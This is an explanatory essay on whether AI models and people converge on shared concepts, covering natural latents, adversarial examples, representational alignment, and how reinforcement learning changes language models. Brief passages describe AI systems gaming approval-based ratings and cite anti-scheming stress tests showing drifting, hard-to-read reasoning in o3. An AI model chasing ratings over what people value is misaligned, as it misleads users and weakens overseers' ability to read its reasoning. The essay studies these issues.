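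The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two blurred photographs of an animal that is equally likely to be a dog or a wolf, and each photograph alone identifies it correctly 90% of the time. Each photograph then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the animal, so the bound is 0.94 bits. But there is only one bit of uncertainty without any photographs, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. If each photograph identified the animal correctly 99.9% of the time, the bound would be 0.02 bits, and Bob's variable would have to distinguish dogs from wolves almost perfectly.

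### What the guarantee leaves out

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both observations and accounts for everything that connects them. The proven error bound also grows with the number of observations, so treating 1,000 rolls of a die as separate observations gives a poor bound for the die's bias. Grouping the same rolls into two batches of 500 would probably give a much better one. The learners also have to agree on how to divide the world into observations.

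Wentworth and Lorell gave up some generality for a cleaner result. According to an introduction to the online version of *Natural Latents*, an earlier paper had allowed latent variables that the observations didn't fully determine. That paper covered more cases, but its guarantee was much less satisfying and needed qualifications throughout.

A more serious limit for this question is that the theorem applies only to learners that already make the same predictions, and learners often stop agreeing when the inputs change. If a model and a person predict the same things about ordinary photographs but different things about satellite images, the theorem applies only to the photographs. It guarantees that a concept carries over between learners in one environment, but not that it carries over from one environment to another.

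Like Wentworth's condition for a good summary, the guarantee covers what information a variable contains, not how it is encoded, so a linear probe might not find Alice's concept in Bob's variable. The theorem also doesn't show that a learner will represent a natural latent at all, though Wentworth and Lorell give an informal argument for expecting it. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the connection between two observations, so it should be useful to a learner with limited capacity. It is also the largest summary that can be recovered from either observation alone, so it should suit a learner that can't rely on any single input.

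They suggest that a similar guarantee could protect scientific concepts. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory explains every connection between those parts, the old theory's natural latents must still be present in the new one. Some philosophers of science would object that concepts often change between theories. Newtonian mass, for example, doesn't depend on who measures it, while the "relativistic mass" of older textbooks does. This shows that two theories can use the same word for different concepts, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem requires the theories' predictions to agree, and a concept whose predictions changed doesn't meet that requirement outside the range where both theories work.

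Critics make a similar objection to temperature, arguing that observers help to create such summaries. They note that a gas of molecules and a gas of light particles both have temperatures, although their constituents have little in common, and that physicists must choose how finely to divide up the possible states before they can calculate quantities such as entropy. The first point is weak because a natural latent doesn't need a single microscopic basis. It only needs something that separate portions of the same system share, which both kinds of gas can provide. The point about choices is stronger, because someone has to decide what counts as a portion and how far apart the portions must be. A learner that interacted with the gas one molecule at a time would have little use for temperature.

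### Agreement that depends on similar conditions

Supporters of the convergent abstraction hypothesis draw an analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but evolved similar bodies because they all had to move quickly through water. But the water favoured that shape only in animals that already had a backbone. Squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water and look nothing like sharks.

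By the same reasoning, learners should agree more on some concepts than on others. Almost any learner in our universe should benefit from arithmetic and the idea of an object that persists, since both make the world much shorter to describe. Learners that act at roughly human scale should also distinguish solids from liquids and containers from obstacles. Only learners that study people or their records are likely to acquire the concepts of money and promises.

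Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that the pressures on a learner are not fully separate from the structure of the world. Wings evolved several times because the physics of flight allows few solutions, so describing the pressure on the animals also describes the structure of the world. This reply is good where the pressure applies to every learner, but weaker where it comes from a training objective or network design, which engineers can change without changing the world. Among vision models trained on the same images, the objective had a large effect on how well the models agreed with people.

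The convergent hypothesis is easier to defend partly because it is a weaker claim. It would predict very little if its supporters could explain any loss of agreement afterwards by some difference in conditions. To make it useful, they have to specify in advance which differences will matter and for which concepts.

An image classifier may label ordinary pictures as people do, but an attacker can cause it to label a picture of an apple as a toaster by making changes too faint for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues investigated what those changes contain. They altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, for example by labelling a dog as a cat. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures, with the mistaken answers as labels. Nearly all these labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network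 could recognise cats in ordinary pictures far better than chance.

The faint patterns were therefore real regularities in the photographs, and networks with other designs could use them too. Neither of the main explanations, human concepts or a summary natural to all learners, can account for networks sharing patterns that people don't use. The convergent hypothesis fits better, since the networks had a task and a type of data in common that human eyes and brains did not share.

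A defender of natural abstractions might answer that a pattern isn't a natural summary if a tiny disturbance can erase it. Wentworth's account of a tree concerns the information that survives at a distance, after noise has obscured the rest. A learner that had to recognise things in motion, in fog and from far away would have less use for faint patterns. This answer is plausible, but it partly supports the opposing case, because the summaries worth learning would then depend on the disturbances a learner meets.

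In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to supply some of what was missing. Their classifier processed each picture at several resolutions at once and combined the results. Attacks on it produced changes that people could understand. For example, attacks turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and leaving the white areas as snow, and an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes. This seemed to show that a network trained on web images could learn the human concept, provided that its design took scale into account.

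That conclusion was too optimistic. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found that the classifier's design had mainly made its weaknesses harder for standard attacks to find, and that stronger attacks succeeded. The understandable changes still suggest that design affects which features a network relies on, but they don't show that the network had learned the human concept.

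### Telling stable structure from human conditions

Ramidi and Scharp defend only the claim that models of different languages and kinds of data share a structure, which they call the Representational Alignment Hypothesis. They separate it from four further claims:

- the shared structure is growing
- it represents the world accurately
- its accuracy is increasing
- it represents reality at the most fundamental level

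All four claims depend on the existence of a shared structure, but that structure could exist even if all four were false. The researchers reject the last claim and take no position on the others. Agreement between today's models is evidence that a shared structure exists, but it doesn't show whether the structure is accurate enough to survive in new conditions.

In their own explanation, as in the hiking example, the patterns in the data come from the world through human experience. An experiment they take from the philosopher John Locke shows that experience can add something of its own. If someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in the same lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. A model that learned to group things as "hot" from human reports would share a concept with people, but the concept would partly reflect how human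 skin senses temperature.

Ramidi and Scharp also use a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In their version, an object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. A learner with the concept "green" and a learner with the concept "grue" would agree about all of these emeralds but disagree about the first one mined in 2050. They use the puzzle to question whether everyday categories are fundamental. It also shows why agreement on past inputs, however much there is, can't by itself guarantee agreement on new ones. The learners must also share something that favours "green", such as a preference for simple rules.

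Training methods could be one source of such preferences. Ramidi and Scharp discuss theoretical work predicting that small changes in training, such as penalising large weights or mixing more varied data, can weaken or break alignment between networks. They also cite findings that more alignment can be harmful when each kind of data contains different information. Detecting sarcasm, for example, may depend on a contradiction between the speaker's tone and words, and making their representations more alike could hide it.

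They propose several ways to separate stable structure from the effects of human conditions. One is to build a simulated world whose underlying factors are known, produce images, sounds and text from it, and train a separate model on each. Researchers could then add noise to one kind of data or leave out parts of the world, and measure when the models stop recovering the factors. This would be a cleaner experiment than comparing web-trained models. But people would still choose the factors, so the simulation could show whether models find the structure its designers put in, not whether the real world has such structure.

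Another proposal is to train models on data from different cultures and compare how they organize the same things. Any differences would have to come from the people or their surroundings. Agreement would be harder to interpret, since cultures borrow from one another and all people have human bodies. Polynesian sailors navigated with concepts that modern sailors find hard to follow, though both crossed the same oceans. A defender of natural abstractions could say that both groups chose from a limited set of useful summaries, but this is a weaker claim than saying there is only one.

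Comparisons between species remove more of the human contribution. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Cichy and colleagues, who compared how the brains of people and macaques responded to the same 92 pictures of objects. The two species' responses had a similar arrangement between about 66 and 141 milliseconds after a picture appeared. As in the earlier comparison of macaques with vision models, language can't explain the resemblance but common ancestry might, so a bat or an octopus would be a more demanding comparison. The most demanding would be an intelligence from another planet, because no feature of life on Earth could explain a match between its concepts and ours.

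Physics gives another reason to doubt that all learners will arrive at one representation. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and the theories don't always join smoothly. Light behaves almost like a set of straight rays when its wavelength is very short. But where curved surfaces focus it into bright lines, such as those on the floor of a swimming pool, ray theory predicts infinite brightness. Describing what happens there takes ideas from wave theory, which more examples of rays wouldn't supply. A model trained on data from one scale might therefore acquire concepts that don't extend to another, and models of galaxies or quantum systems might have little use for everyday categories.

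One response is to train a single model on data from every scale. Critics answer that the data would still come from human instruments, at resolutions people chose for their own purposes. That is true, but people who design a telescope don't decide what it will detect, and its results can contradict their beliefs. The argument from physics is also stronger against the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts a single model of reality, than against natural abstractions. Physicists treat light as rays for some problems and as waves for others, and another learner could do the same. Each concept would be natural within its range, though in practice it would be hard to know where that range ends.

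### Concepts that only people can supply

For some concepts, dependence on human data is an advantage. A learner could not tell that an object is money just by measuring its paper or metal; it would also have to study how people behave towards the object. The same is true of promises, politeness and ownership. A model that learned only from physics might be very capable without representing any of these concepts. Human writing makes them easier to learn and shows how people use them.

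Moral concepts are the most important case for AI alignment. If "good" were natural in the strong sense, any capable learner that studied people would find roughly the same concept, and changes to its data or training would not easily remove it. More modestly, social animals that cooperate with many non-relatives may tend to converge on the concept. Human cultures would then share much of it, while an intelligent species that lived like ants might not. A model could still learn it from human text, because the text reflects a social history that the model never had.

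If a shared concept depends on training data, developers must keep supplying the right data to maintain it. They could change the data next year, and we can't tell from today's agreement whether models and people would still share the concept.

Even while the human data last, a system that can represent what people value can also represent what they say they value, or what they will approve of when they rate an answer. Training that rewards approval favours the last of these wherever the three differ. Ordinary conversations contain few such differences, but a system that searches hard for high ratings would tend to find them, just as a search for images with high toaster scores finds some that aren't toasters. A system can also have a concept without being guided by it, as people understand both selfishness and altruism, whichever they practise.

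### Training that relies less on human examples

Language models now provide a partial test of what happens when human-made data has less influence. Developers first train them to predict human text, then often train them further by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and is rewarded for successful ones. Software can check answers to mathematics and programming problems, so nobody has to demonstrate the reasoning.

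Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI should go much further in this direction, because high-quality human data are running out in some fields and a system that imitates people can't easily discover what people don't know. They propose agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. The rewards would be based on measurements of the world, such as a person's heart rate or the level of carbon dioxide in the air, rather than on a person's opinion of a proposed action. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that began with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated around 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

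They expect the agents' reasoning to change too, because human language is unlikely to be the best medium for thought. Imitation can also preserve mistakes. They suggest that a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. To get beyond the human theories it learned, a system has to make predictions, act and observe the results.

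In this example, the physical world was the same in both periods, so any difference between the two models' concepts would come from human data. If further experience led both models to the same theory, that agreement would come from the world. Silver and Sutton's argument is compatible with an agent keeping some human concepts. An agent that had to keep someone healthy would still need to distinguish sleep from exercise, whether or not it used those words.

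DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known early case of a language model whose reasoning developed this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model trained on text and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The rewards depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its reasoning was often hard to read, and it mixed languages.

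For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. So rewarding correct answers had not been enough to preserve ordinary wording. OpenAI's o3, a more advanced system, showed a similar change. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) quotes reasoning in which o3 uses words such as "watchers" and "disclaim" in ways that don't match normal English.

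### Changed words and changed concepts

A model's wording can become strange without its concepts changing. A bilingual mathematician might write "prime" in English on one line and in Chinese on the next, and mean the same thing both times. Training that doesn't reward readability does not discourage a model from mixing languages in this way. A model could also keep using a familiar word after training has changed the concept it stands for.

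To tell these cases apart, researchers could train a linear probe for a concept before reinforcement learning and test it afterwards. If the old probe failed, they could train a new one on the changed model. They could also give both versions of the model a task that doesn't depend on how it phrases its reasoning, such as choosing the odd one out of three objects.

| Result after reinforcement learning | Most likely meaning |
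|---|---|
| The wording differs, but the old probe works and the choices are the same | The model expresses the same concept in other words |
| The old probe fails, a new one works and the choices are the same | The information is still there in a different arrangement |
| Both probes work, but the choices differ | The model has the concept and uses it differently |
| Both probes fail and the choices differ | The concept has weakened or disappeared |

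Studies have examined how much reinforcement learning changes a network, but most did not cover human concepts. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the parameters of ten models before and after such training. Only 5–30% of the parameters had changed noticeably. When the researchers trained only those parameters, they obtained almost the same model.

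Rounding may explain part of this. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that the number format used in training hides many very small updates, so the changes are less sparse than they seem. They also found that reinforcement learning left the directions that matter most in each set of weights largely unchanged, while training on worked examples altered them. However, both studies describe weights, and a small change in weights can have a large effect on what a network does.

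Two further studies looked at representations directly. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, some by reinforcement learning and some on worked solutions. Training on worked solutions considerably changed the model's representations and word choice, even on non-mathematical material. Reinforcement learning preserved much more of the original structure. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report a similar difference in *RL's Razor* and propose a reason for it.

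Their reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already gives, so it tends to find a successful way of behaving that is close to the old one. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(new, old) = Σ new(x) × log [ new(x) / old(x) ]

Suppose a model solves a type of problem by method A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only B and C give the right answer. If training removes A but keeps the ratio of B to C, the model will use B 75% of the time and C 25%. Its divergence from the original model is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. If the model is instead trained on worked solutions that all use C, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both versions always give the right answer, but the first keeps more of the original mix of methods.

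In these experiments, training with rewards disturbed the model less than training on human examples, though one might expect rewards to be the quickest way to lose human concepts. Much of what the model kept had originally come from human text. The comparison therefore shows how well reinforcement learning preserves an existing structure, but not whether that structure would have appeared without human data.

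The result also may not hold for much longer training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the original models caught up or overtook them with many. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) dispute this as a general rule in *ProRL*, where longer training on more varied tasks led to solutions that the original model didn't find in any number of attempts. A model that discovers new methods has more opportunity to acquire new concepts.

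None of these studies compared the models' concepts with people's before and after training. A good way to test this would be to save copies of one text-trained model at regular stages of reinforcement learning. Researchers could give every copy the same odd-one-out choices and probes, covering physical categories such as animals and liquids and social ones such as gifts and debts. They would also give a second series of copies the same amount of further training on human text, to measure how much the concepts drift without reinforcement learning.

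The tasks would need to be chosen as carefully as the measurements. Training on mathematics and programming gives a model little reason to revise its concept of a gift, so if that concept stayed stable, it might only be because the training never affected it. With tasks that involved physical objects and other agents, the model's physical concepts might stay close to people's while its social ones drifted. That would support the view that the world maintains some shared concepts and human data maintains the rest. If both kinds drifted only when the goals changed, the convergent abstraction hypothesis would explain the result better.
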